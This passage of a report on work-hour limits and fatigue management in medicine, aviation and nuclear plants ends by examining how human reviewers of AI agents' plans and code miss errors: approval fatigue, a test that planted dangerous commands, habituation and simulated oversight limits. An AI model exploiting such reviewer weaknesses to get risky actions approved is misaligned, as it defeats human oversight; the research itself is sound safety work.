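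Several countries are still cutting residents' hours. Daitch and colleagues wrote their review partly because some hospitals in Israel had recently cut residents' shifts from 26 hours to 19. South Korea has limited residents to 80 hours a week since 2017 and has been testing a 72-hour limit.

The Korean trial seems to have moved some of the work to more senior doctors. In *주 72시간 근무에 전공의 만족도↑... 교수부담·숙련도 저하 우려*, an article on the Korean news site Insight, Hong (2026) reports that the shorter week reduced residents' fatigue and increased their satisfaction, but that hospitals kept it going by adding to the burden on the specialists who supervise them. Some people also worried that residents would become less skilled. Evidence for this from elsewhere is mixed. Of 20 studies of surgical specialties that Daitch and colleagues reviewed separately, about half reported that residents performed fewer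 operations after their hours fell, while most of the others found no difference.

Shifting work to senior doctors could be the more serious problem. In Boston, senior residents and nurses caught many of the interns' errors before they reached a patient. If supervisors take over the work residents no longer have time for, they become more tired and have less time to check for errors, but the reform would still look successful in a study that measured only the residents.

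Some hospitals are reorganising the work instead. Cedar News' *Korea University Medical Center Overhauls Resident Training With Intern Lounge, Five-Person Teams* (2026) reports that the centre's internal medicine department has introduced shifts in teams of five, because of difficulties when residents took the day off after a night on duty. A team can share knowledge of its patients, so when one resident is away, another who knows the patients can care for them. Whether this reduces errors will depend on whether the teams have enough people, and measuring the effect will require counting supervisors' errors as well as residents'.

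## Can fatigue be measured instead of inferred from hours?

The 16-hour cap in the iCOMPARE trial gave interns only 11 more minutes of sleep a day. A prescriptive limit controls how long people work, but it is the same for someone who slept for three hours as for someone who slept for eight. Some employers therefore estimate fatigue from each person's roster, or test for it directly, and adjust the work accordingly. This can be more accurate than counting hours, but it helps only if somebody acts on the result.

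### How a fatigue risk management system works

A fatigue risk management system (FRMS) is the formal version of this approach. A US airline may exceed the limits in Part 117 only under an FRMS that the FAA has approved as at least as safe as those limits. The FAA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Aviation Safety* (2010) describes the parts that every FRMS shares, which each operator should adapt to its own conditions.

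Suppose an airline wants pilots who start at 3 a.m. to fly two flights in a 10-hour duty, an hour longer than Part 117 allows. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The airline collects data from pilots on similar duties, such as the hours they actually worked, their sleep, their reaction times and their fatigue reports.
2. Its safety staff estimate how tired pilots will be at each stage of the duty and how much damage a mistake could do then. Fatigue during the landing matters more than fatigue while parking.
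3. The airline changes the schedule to reduce the risk, for example by keeping the previous afternoon free for sleep or adding a third pilot.
4. The regulator examines the plan and allows a trial.
5. During the trial, the airline monitors the pilots and compares them with pilots on a duty within the normal limits.
6. The regulator checks the results and decides whether to approve the system. The airline keeps monitoring after approval, because traffic, staff and schedules change.

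The *Hand Book FRMS* (2020) from Bahrain's aviation regulator, BCAA, provides for full approval, an extension or refusal at the end of a trial.

An FRMS can account for things that a fixed limit cannot, such as a noisy hotel or a long drive to work. But it is much harder to check. An inspector can compare a roster with a 10-hour limit in minutes, while judging an FRMS requires someone who understands the data. The airline that wants the longer duty also gathers most of the evidence for it. An FRMS also needs staff, which the FAA's own system for air traffic controllers largely lacked.

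### How a biomathematical model works

Few employers can measure everyone's fatigue, so many use a biomathematical model, which is software that predicts fatigue from a work schedule. According to the FAA, most of these models build on the two-process model described earlier. One of the best known is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), which Steven Hursh and colleagues developed for the US military.

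SAFTE's main inputs are the times when a person works and sleeps. If nobody has recorded the sleep, the software estimates it from the work schedule. The model represents the capacity to perform as a reservoir that drains while the person is awake and refills during sleep. Its output is a percentage, where 100 is roughly the best performance of a fully rested person:

effectiveness = 100 × (reservoir level ÷ reservoir capacity) + body-clock adjustment − sleep inertia

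As a simplified example, suppose the reservoir loses 1 point for each hour awake and gains 2 for each hour asleep, so that 8 hours of sleep exactly replaces 16 hours awake. Two people wake up at 7 a.m. with full reservoirs. That night, one sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. and the other from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. Both then stay up for a night shift.

| | Slept 8 hours | Slept 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir at 7 a.m. | 100 | 91 |
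| Reservoir at 3 p.m. | 92 | 83 |
| Reservoir at 3 a.m. | 80 | 71 |
| Effectiveness at 3 a.m., if the body clock takes off 8 points | 72 | 63 |

In the full model, the reservoir refills faster when it is emptier. The body clock also has a larger effect when the reservoir is low, which fits Dijk's finding that the clock affects people most when they have been awake for a long time.

There is some evidence that such scores predict accidents. The FAA describes a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration in which a biomathematical model predicted from work schedules alone when accidents were more likely. Later work found that the model also predicted more property damage in accidents at higher levels of fatigue. This makes a model useful for comparing two rosters before anyone works them.

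The score is much less useful for deciding whether one person should work tonight. The FAA explains that these models describe an average person who needs about 8 hours of sleep and is neither a morning nor an evening type. Most also assume that the person was fully rested at the start of the period. Two colleagues on the same roster therefore get the same score, even if one has a new baby or is unusually sensitive to sleep loss.

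The sleep estimate can also be badly wrong. In studies cited by the FAA, pilots who had 5 hours to rest in bunks during long flights slept for about 3 hours, and those who had 7 hours slept for 3 hours 25 minutes. A model that assumed sleep through the whole 7 hours would count twice as much sleep as those pilots got. The FAA therefore advises checking the estimate separately for each group of workers, especially those who work nights or sleep on duty.

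### The Sydney near-collision

A fatigue score can also be accurate about the risk without affecting who works. On the morning of 27 July 2026, a turboprop was landing at Sydney Airport when a controller cleared a Boeing 737 to cross the same runway. The aircraft, carrying 209 people in total, stopped about 120 metres apart. Investigators gave the event the most serious rating on the international scale, which only two other runway incidents in Australia had received since 2003, according to Xinhua's *Near miss between aircraft on Sydney Airport runway* (2026).

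*Sydney airport near-miss involved controllers flagged as high-fatigue risk* (Oladipo, Reuters, 2026) reports that the fatigue system had rated five of the ten controllers on duty as high risk. A shift manager called this "a bit insane" in a recorded call after the event. The system estimates risk from factors such as workload and scheduling, and does not test whether anyone is tired.

ATSB's *Air traffic control procedural error and serious runway incursion* (2026), a preliminary report by Australia's transport safety investigator, gives ratings of high for two of the three controllers directly involved and medium for the third. All three told investigators that they had felt alert or had no concerns about fatigue.

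Those high ratings did not prevent anyone from working. Airservices Australia, the government agency that employs the controllers, may assign people with a high rating to a shift if it does a formal risk assessment and a supervisor or manager accepts the result. It can then reduce the risk with extra breaks, different duties or an early finish. Two controllers told Oladipo that people routinely work with high ratings, and that heavy traffic and short staffing make these measures hard to apply. One said they had never seen the agency take a controller off duty for fatigue.

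The rosters suggest that a simple rest limit would have caught the same problem:

| Controller | Planned finish on 26 July | Start on 27 July | Planned time off | Predicted fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway controller going on a break | 11 p.m. | 7 a.m. | 8 hours | High |
| Ground controller | 11 p.m. | 6 a.m. | 7 hours | High |
| Runway controller taking over | Off sick | 7 a.m. | More than a day | Medium |

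The first two gaps are both shorter than the current American minimum of 10 hours and the British minimum of 12. The third row shows another weakness of roster data, because a day off sick looks like rest on a roster even though illness can ruin a night's sleep.

Investigators have not found that fatigue caused the near-collision. The ATSB's report contains no analysis or findings, and AAP's *‘Under strain’* (2026) describes fatigue and strained resources only as possible factors under investigation. The handover is another possible factor. The first runway controller was leaving for a break that Airservices required because of the high rating, and briefed a colleague in 25 seconds. The briefing mentioned that the turboprop had been told to roll to the end of the runway. The turboprop landed seven seconds later, and the new controller assumed it would turn off at an earlier exit. The break,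 meant to reduce fatigue, had therefore put a handover at a critical moment, whether or not anyone was tired.

Australia's rules required Airservices to have an approved FRMS by September 2024. Two years later, the aviation regulator still had not approved one, and Airservices was operating under an exemption until 28 February 2027. On the day the ATSB published its report, the government appointed a panel to oversee staffing, rosters and other improvements at Sydney, according to Australian Flying's *Independent panel to oversee Sydney air traffic control* (2026).

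### Testing the person directly

A test can detect impairment that a roster does not show. The simplest test is a short version of the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), taken before each shift. NASA's study of controllers used a five-minute version, which would be practical in most control rooms. The software compares the result with the person's own rested score, because some people are naturally slower.

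A test before a night shift can miss fatigue, because people short of sleep can react normally at a favourable hour and very slowly later in the night. The employer would need to repeat the test during the shift. People can also make an effort for five minutes that they could not keep up for an hour, or deliberately respond slowly on the test they take when rested so that later scores look normal.

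Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few people are unfit for work. Suppose 50 people in every 1,000 arrive unfit, and the test detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 40 unfit people and 95 fit ones, so about 70% of the alarms would be false. With a 2% false-alarm rate, it would flag only 19 fit people. These rates are invented, but an employer should know the real ones for its own kind of work before using a test to send people home.

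Cameras can measure eyelid closure continuously without interrupting work, which suits people who face a screen or a road. A common measure is the share of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. But slow, drooping eyelids are a sign that someone is already drowsy, so the warning comes late. Cameras may give no warning at all of the kind of failure that Hanna and colleagues recorded, in which tired radiologists looked straight at a fracture and did not recognise it.

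Wearable sleep trackers replace the weakest part of the biomathematical models, a guess about sleep, with a measurement. Wrist devices infer sleep mainly from stillness, often with heart rate as well, so they tend to count time lying awake as sleep. The NASA and European field studies therefore combined wrist monitors with sleep logs or diaries. A tracker can show that a person spent only four hours in bed, but it does not measure how well that person will work.

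The simplest method is to ask workers how tired they are. They know about things a roster doesn't show, such as a new baby, noisy neighbours or a fever. But people who are short of sleep often misjudge their own state, and the Sydney controllers' accounts did not match their predicted risk. The mismatch does not show which was right, because the prediction was not a test of any individual controller. A worker's report of being too tired deserves to be taken seriously, even though a report of feeling fine is weak evidence of fitness.

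### Why tired pilots stay silent

Some people know they are unfit and still do not report it. EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* describes an online survey from August and September 2026, with 7,198 responses to its central questions. It asked pilots what they usually did when fatigue made them unfit for duty:

- 37.2% reported that they were unfit because of fatigue
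- 24.2% flew without reporting it
- 16.8% reported sick

Only the first of these answers gives the airline accurate information. The other two add up to 41%, so an airline that relied on fatigue reports could easily conclude that a bad schedule was safe. A pilot who calls in sick at least stays off the aircraft, but the airline records the absence as illness.

Fear of the consequences probably explains some of this silence. Of the respondents, 69.1% were at least slightly concerned about what would happen if they refused to extend a duty, although European rules forbid airlines from punishing them for refusing. Only 11.9% said they trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue.

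The survey cannot show how common this is among all European pilots, because respondents chose to take part and tired or angry pilots may have been more likely to do so. A consultancy analysed the answers, but the survey was commissioned by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions and is campaigning for stronger protection for those who report fatigue. Even so, thousands of pilots described the same weakness, and anyone running an FRMS that depends on honest reports needs to check whether it has that weakness too.

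### US nuclear plants

American nuclear plants combine fixed limits with assessments of individuals. The rules are in Subpart I of 10 CFR Part 26, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces them. eCFR's *Work hours* sets these main limits:

- 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any 7 days
- a break of at least 10 hours between shifts, or 8 when a crew is changing to a different schedule
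- a break of at least 34 hours in any 9 days
- either a minimum number of days off or an average of no more than 54 hours a week over up to six weeks

The 54-hour option came later, after the industry complained that the rules on days off were too complex and inflexible and asked for a weekly average instead (Federal Register, 2011). An average is simpler, but a worker could work three weeks of 72 hours and three of 36 and still comply. None of these limits is lower at night, so by themselves they protect poorly against the circadian low.

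The individual assessments partly make up for this. eCFR's *Fatigue assessments* requires a plant to assess a worker who seems less than alert, who reports being too tired to work, or who was involved in certain accidents or other events. The plant can skip the assessment if a worker who reports being too tired gets at least 10 hours off, which gives managers a reason to send the person home. A trained supervisor normally does the assessment face to face, and it must cover recent sleep loss, fatigue built up over time and the body clock. The person who noticed the problem must not do the assessment.

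Under the regulation, a plant may not conclude that a worker is fit solely because the worker's hours are within the limits. Adding this provision would improve almost any duty-time rule.

Plants can also waive the limits, but eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions* sets strict conditions. A shift manager or a senior manager at the site must decide that the waiver is necessary for safety or security. A supervisor must then assess the worker in person, no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and consider at least the past 14 days of work. The plant must record its reasons. A waiver isn't justified if someone else is available. In NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, staff considered a case in which a second security officer was present and answered that the plant should send the first one home.

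Once a year, each plant must review who worked more than 54 hours a week on average, who needed more than one waiver and whether it has enough staff. It also reports its waivers to the NRC. These requirements make it difficult to present a permanent staff shortage as a series of emergencies, which a system like Sydney's could allow without them.

The NRC may soon receive less of this information. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would end the yearly reporting of fatigue data to the commission. It would also add an exception for times when outside events force staff to stay on site. The law firm Pillsbury explains that plants could use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days instead of requesting one waiver after another. The exception is reasonable for a hurricane or an epidemic. Ending the reports is harder to justify, because a plant is under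 much less pressure to hire people if no one else reads its waivers.

The limits do not cover everyone whose mistakes could matter. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, the NRC narrowed the rule to hands-on workers, such as operators, maintenance workers and security staff. It left out engineers because a second engineer must check their calculations and a third person must approve them. That reasoning relies on the checkers being alert. A plan reviewer is the checker, often the only one, so it does not justify exempting reviewers.

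### Privacy and the EU AI Act

Measuring fatigue reveals much more about workers than counting their hours does. A sleep tracker records evenings and weekends as well as nights before work, and its data can suggest illness, pregnancy or heavy drinking. Workers who expect a manager to see this data may not wear the tracker.

The American nuclear rule allows plants to ask only for the personal information they need to assess fatigue. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to health data, which can include sleep records. Employers there cannot safely rely on workers' consent to collect such data, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

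The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But recital 18, in the Act's explanatory introduction, classes fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. It mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. An employer that used a fatigue-detection camera to detect boredom or frustration could still break the ban.

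A fatigue detector that falls outside the ban could still be in the Act's high-risk category if an employer used it to assign tasks based on individual behaviour, or to monitor and evaluate staff. Employers must tell workers before they use a high-risk system and have a competent person oversee it. The simplest way to protect privacy is to collect less data. A reaction test that gives the supervisor only a pass or a fail, and never enters the person's performance record, is much easier to defend than a continuous record of sleep.

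### Choosing between limits and measurements

Fixed limits have a large advantage over any measurement of fatigue because they do not depend on the judgment of a tired worker or a manager who needs to fill a shift. They are also cheap to enforce. But a lawful schedule can still leave someone exhausted, as it does for many pilots on night duties. Models are better suited to designing rosters, for which employers need an average, and individual tests are better suited to finding workers the roster did not protect.

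The harm a wrong measurement can do depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workers are unfit by the end of a 10-hour shift, and a test detects 80% of them. If everyone goes home at 10 hours anyway, the 40 workers the test misses go home too. If workers who pass can stay another two hours, those 40 can keep working while impaired. Employers should therefore be much more willing to use a test to end a shift early than to extend one.

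There can be good reasons to exceed a fixed limit. A crew that has to stop at noon in a distant time zone may sleep badly in a hotel and be more tired on the flight home than if they had worked an hour longer and rested at a better time. An employer can use an FRMS to test whether that is true, and the FAA panel's advice to combine such a system with fixed limits allows for such exceptions. But the employer needs to decide in advance which result will take a person off duty, and have a rested replacement available.

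## What is known about fatigue in people who supervise AI systems?

Scientists have tested tired pilots, controllers and doctors for decades, but no published study appears to have tested whether people review AI plans or code less accurately after a long shift or a short night's sleep. Research on people who supervise AI covers their mental effort, their habits and how many requests they have already answered. It shows that reviewers often approve things they should reject, and that they may do so more often as a session goes on. It is still unknown how much a night's sleep would reduce these errors.

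### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, describes mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond what a person's mind can handle. Among workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

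Overseeing AI was the most tiring way of using it. Fortune (2026) reports that people whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. It also reports that some respondents noticed more small mistakes in their work, and Bedard and colleagues likewise link "brain fry" to errors.

The BCG survey is weak evidence that oversight causes errors. It questioned people only once, so it cannot separate the effect of oversight from the effect of a demanding job that includes a lot of it. It also defined brain fry as fatigue caused by AI, so anyone who answered yes had accepted that explanation. Respondents reported their own errors, which leaves out any they didn't notice. BCG advises companies on using AI and may benefit if managers want help with this problem.

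The survey is more useful for describing what tires people. ITPro quotes the researchers' view that oversight is hardest when AI also increases people's workload, because they then have to watch more results in the same time. Residents in the ROSTERS trial had a similar problem when shorter shifts left each of them with more patients.

### Why a 97% approval rate does not prove fatigue

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company thinks many people approve out of habit, and calls the problem approval fatigue. This use of "fatigue" is looser than ICAO's, because a well-rested person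 can also approve out of habit.

A high approval rate is what a perfect reviewer would produce if nearly all the requests were safe. Suppose two reviewers each answer 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 18 | 3 |
| Safe requests rejected | 12 | 27 |
| Total approved | 970 | 970 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 2 | 17 |

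Both reviewers approve 97% of requests, so an employer who tracked only approvals could not tell them apart. But the careless reviewer lets through more than eight times as many dangerous requests as the other.

When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. This is encouraging for plan review because users seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a command that follows dozens of others. But a programmer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans people would catch.

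Some requests are also impossible to judge from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. The paper attributes this partly to decision fatigue, because the alternative could be hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do, and a rested user would have just as much trouble judging those.

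### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out what people miss. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about, and approving the command did no harm.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the best evidence so far that people who supervise AI get worse at it within a session.

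The fall may not be due to fatigue. Anthropic reports the number of earlier requests but not how long people had worked, how they had slept or what time it was. The prevalence effect described earlier could produce the same fall, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests expects another. Anthropic also does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If the testers who clicked fastest were the most likely to reach 50 requests, the group that saw the command late would contain more people who were careless from the start.

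The testers were also working on someone else's project, where a mistake would not hurt them, and people may be more careful with their own systems. But even the early rate was very low, so limits on session length alone would leave most of the danger.

Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The check caught 800 that the human tester had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that the check allowed. These results strongly support automated screening of routine commands, but they are weaker support for removing people from decisions like the grid reviewer's, which depend on facts outside the software. Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of cases in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The company still recommends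 human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Seven months of code review

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change in 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved outright | 27.9% | 42.4% |
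| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In January 2025 the reviewers approved AI code less often than human-written code in the same projects, and by June they approved it about 10 percentage points more often. They did not become more lenient in general, and the typical size of the AI's changes stayed the same.

Improvement in the AI agents is the obvious alternative explanation. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They argue that the fall in comments points to habit, because a reviewer who had sensibly come to trust the code would approve more but still inspect it as closely. That argument is not very strong, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and an approval normally needs fewer comments than a request for changes.

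The median wait before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog and may have encouraged people to hurry. But the study counts each person's past reviews over months and doesn't measure hours worked that day or sleep the night before. If the cause is habit, a duty cap would do little to help. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check after a long run of approvals.

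### Faults that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which fault detection improved as the session went on. Thirty-six people worked on six short programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one had a fault that made an automatic test fail, and one had a fault that the test did not detect. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

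They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| | Silent faults fixed |
|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 |
| Second round, after seeing their results | 18 of 35 |
| Directly after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 |
| With one correct task in between | 1 of 11 |

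The second round should have gone worse if fatigue had been the main influence, but feedback, practice or both outweighed any tiredness that had built up. The last two rows suggest that people become more careful after a visible failure, but may relax again after a single sound result. Those rows come from very few people, and the tasks differed a lot in difficulty.

The study also shows that careful review is hard to recognise from the outside. People who fixed a silent fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, and spent more of that time not typing. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish the two groups. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. Sixteen people fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost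 one point more thorough on the one they fixed.

### Sleep and working hours

*Need for Sleep* (2018), the closest experiment on sleep, found that novice programmers who had gone a night without sleep wrote software that worked less well. Reviewing code takes some of the same skills as writing it, but a reviewer has to suspect a fault before looking for it, whereas a programmer can run the program and see it fail.

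Some researchers assume that fatigue affects reviewers. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) lists the end of the working day and the time after lunch as triggers for poor code review, and proposes reminders to stop. The assumption is reasonable, but it isn't enough to set a specific limit on working hours.

Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by planting faults in AI plans and having the same people review them after a normal night's sleep and after a short one, or early and late in a shift. They would first have to agree on which plans are faulty. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asked three AI personas with different attitudes to risk to classify 125 agent actions, such as deleting files or deploying software. The most cautious persona classified 45 as safe and the most pragmatic 87. If human experts disagreed as much, some apparent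 misses in the experiment would be differences of opinion.

### FALCON

Without such measurements, engineers have built systems on assumed fatigue curves. One is FALCON, the method from Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, which divides cases between an AI system and a tiring expert. It estimates fatigue from the number of cases the expert has handled so far, excluding those sent to the AI, and assumes the expert does not recover until the next session.

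The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines:

accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases the person has handled, m is the number at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its lowest level, and k sets how steep the fall is. In one example, accuracy peaks at 100% and can fall to 70%, with k at 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, m would be 37.5, and the person would be about 96% accurate after 20 cases and 73% after 60.

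FALCON learns by trial and error when to use the person's limited attention. It might send a hard case to a fresh person, but leave a similar case to the AI once the person's accuracy has dropped below the AI's. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four methods that ignore fatigue, using a set of everyday images. The scores below are roughly the average accuracy across every possible division of the work between person and AI, after training on the fatigue pattern in question:

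| How fast the simulated people tire | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| At a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Quickly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

Across four sets of images, including tissue slides and photographs labelled by emotion, the advantage over the next-best method ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 points. These results show that knowing a person's fatigue curve would help in dividing the work, but they can't show what the curve looks like because all the people were simulated.

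FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and assumes that everyone starts the session rested. It relieves a tired person by letting the AI decide, which is the larger obstacle for plan review. If an organisation requires human approval because the AI has no access to the shift log, it needs a second, rested person to take over instead.

### A simulated limit on oversight

Turan's simulation asks how many actions a safety filter should send to a human reviewer. If it sends too few, dangerous actions run without review. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

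r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th action and then loses two percentage points with each further one. By the 45th action the chance is 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

With that capacity, the safest policy sent 64% of the 125 actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. In this model, more human review makes the system less safe past a certain point.

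Turan assumed this curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. Almost any curve that falls steeply enough would produce a similar pattern. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Because the simulated reviewer never recovers, the model cannot be used to estimate how long a break or a shift should be.

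If reviewers do get worse as the number of requests grows, an organisation that sends every trivial step for approval is using up attention it needs for the dangerous ones. It could reduce the number of requests without limiting reviewers' hours, by letting harmless and reversible steps run without approval and grouping the rest into a plan.

### Breaks, rotations and shifts

The most direct call for scheduling rules comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires, both within a session and over months as people lose practice. Among many other measures, they propose three kinds of scheduling:

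- enforced breaks, so that no session runs long enough to dull a person's attention
- rotations between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI
- shifts that divide long or high-stakes supervision among several people

Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks and rotations work even when a person's judgment is already failing. This is a good reason to make them compulsory, because sleep-deprived people are poor judges of their own state. The paper argues for a position without testing the measures, and it gives no figures for how long sessions or breaks should last.

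They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a rotation or retraining. One miss would be a fairly poor sign of fatigue, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. A run of misses by someone who usually catches planted errors would be stronger evidence. Employers could also watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Staff who know the software times them might leave a plan open for longer without reading it.

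Rotations address the loss of knowledge, which rest cannot restore. A reviewer who has not worked on the grid without AI for two years will still lack what they need to question a plan after a good night's sleep. The paper therefore also recommends regular practice without AI.

### What the law requires of people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

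Neither article mentions working hours, breaks or fatigue. "Support" could arguably include enough rest and colleagues, but an inspector would have no number to enforce. The closest thing to a staffing rule is in Article 14, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border work.

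European data-protection law deals with decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan. In 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities adopted guidelines that require human involvement in these decisions to be more than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who clicks through hundreds of cases at 4 a.m. might well fail to meet that standard, but the guidelines don't limit the number of cases or hours.

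General labour law offers more protection. The EU's Working Time Directive entitles most employees to 11 consecutive hours of rest a day and limits the average working week to 48 hours. Night workers whose job involves special hazards or heavy mental strain may work no more than 8 hours in 24. Countries can make exceptions for services that must run continuously, such as electricity supply, if workers get equivalent rest later. A European grid reviewer may therefore have a stricter limit on night duty than a British air traffic controller, but has no limit on time on task or on the number of plans reviewed. US federal law requires overtime pay for many workers but sets no general cap on adults' hours.

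Germany's rules on driverless vehicles cover a job very similar to plan review. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas. If a vehicle cannot continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor assesses the proposal and decides whether to allow it. The Act defines the supervisor's duties but sets no special limit on hours, so ordinary German working-time law applies. That law normally allows 8 hours a day, or 10 if the average stays at 8.

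Lorry drivers in the EU must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. That limit could reasonably apply to someone who steers a lorry from a control room, but it fits a supervisor poorly, because a supervisor might not drive at all. They might wait for three hours and then have to judge proposals from six vehicles in ten minutes.

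## Would plan reviewers need comparable limits, and what would they cost?

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, for drones flying beyond their operators' sight, comes closer to a duty-time limit for people who supervise automated systems than the EU's AI Act or German traffic law does. The drones largely fly themselves, while a flight coordinator monitors one or more of them and can intervene. According to Pilot Institute, an online flight school, the rule would limit these staff to 14 hours of work a day and 50 a week, and require 10 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review.

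The proposed limits are loose. A coordinator could work from 7 p.m. to 9 a.m., through the whole circadian low, while an American air traffic controller may handle traffic for only 10 hours. The proposal would also require each drone's manufacturer to publish how many aircraft one coordinator can supervise. This is a kind of volume cap, and it is more useful for plan review than the hour limits.

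The argument for giving plan reviewers limits of their own has four premises:

1. A miss can cause serious or irreversible harm.
2. Fatigue makes misses materially more common.
3. Reviewers and their employers will not correct this unaided.
4. A limit reduces misses even after its side effects.

A job needs limits only if it meets all four conditions. Supervising running plans or approving irreversible ones at night probably meets all four. For people who read routine plans by day, the case for limiting hours is weaker, and a cap on how much they review would matter more.

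### Plans that can wait until morning

Most AI plans will not cause a blackout. Someone can undo a bad change to a document, and a plan to build a factory can wait until a rested person has read it. This is a good argument against imposing limits on everyone who approves AI plans, but it also makes limits less disruptive. If a plan can wait, a ban on approving it at 4 a.m. delays it by a few hours. Night staff would still have to review the urgent plans, which can often do the most damage.

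Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend that software handle low-risk, reversible actions automatically and that people review any action that is irreversible, novel or high in impact, or about which the system has low confidence. But sorting plans into these categories is difficult. The majority view of three AI personas matched Turan's own labels for only 74% of 125 agent actions. An employer would be wise to treat a plan as irreversible until someone has shown that it can be undone.

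Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced in a guide to human oversight by Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025), also requires oversight measures to be in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could therefore argue that a grid operator owes its reviewers more rest than a warehouse operator does.

### How much fatigue costs when reviewers miss so much anyway

The programmers whom Anthropic tested rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If human review achieves so little, protecting it from fatigue may seem pointless. The number of misses that fatigue adds is

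extra misses = faulty plans × (share caught when rested − share caught when tired)

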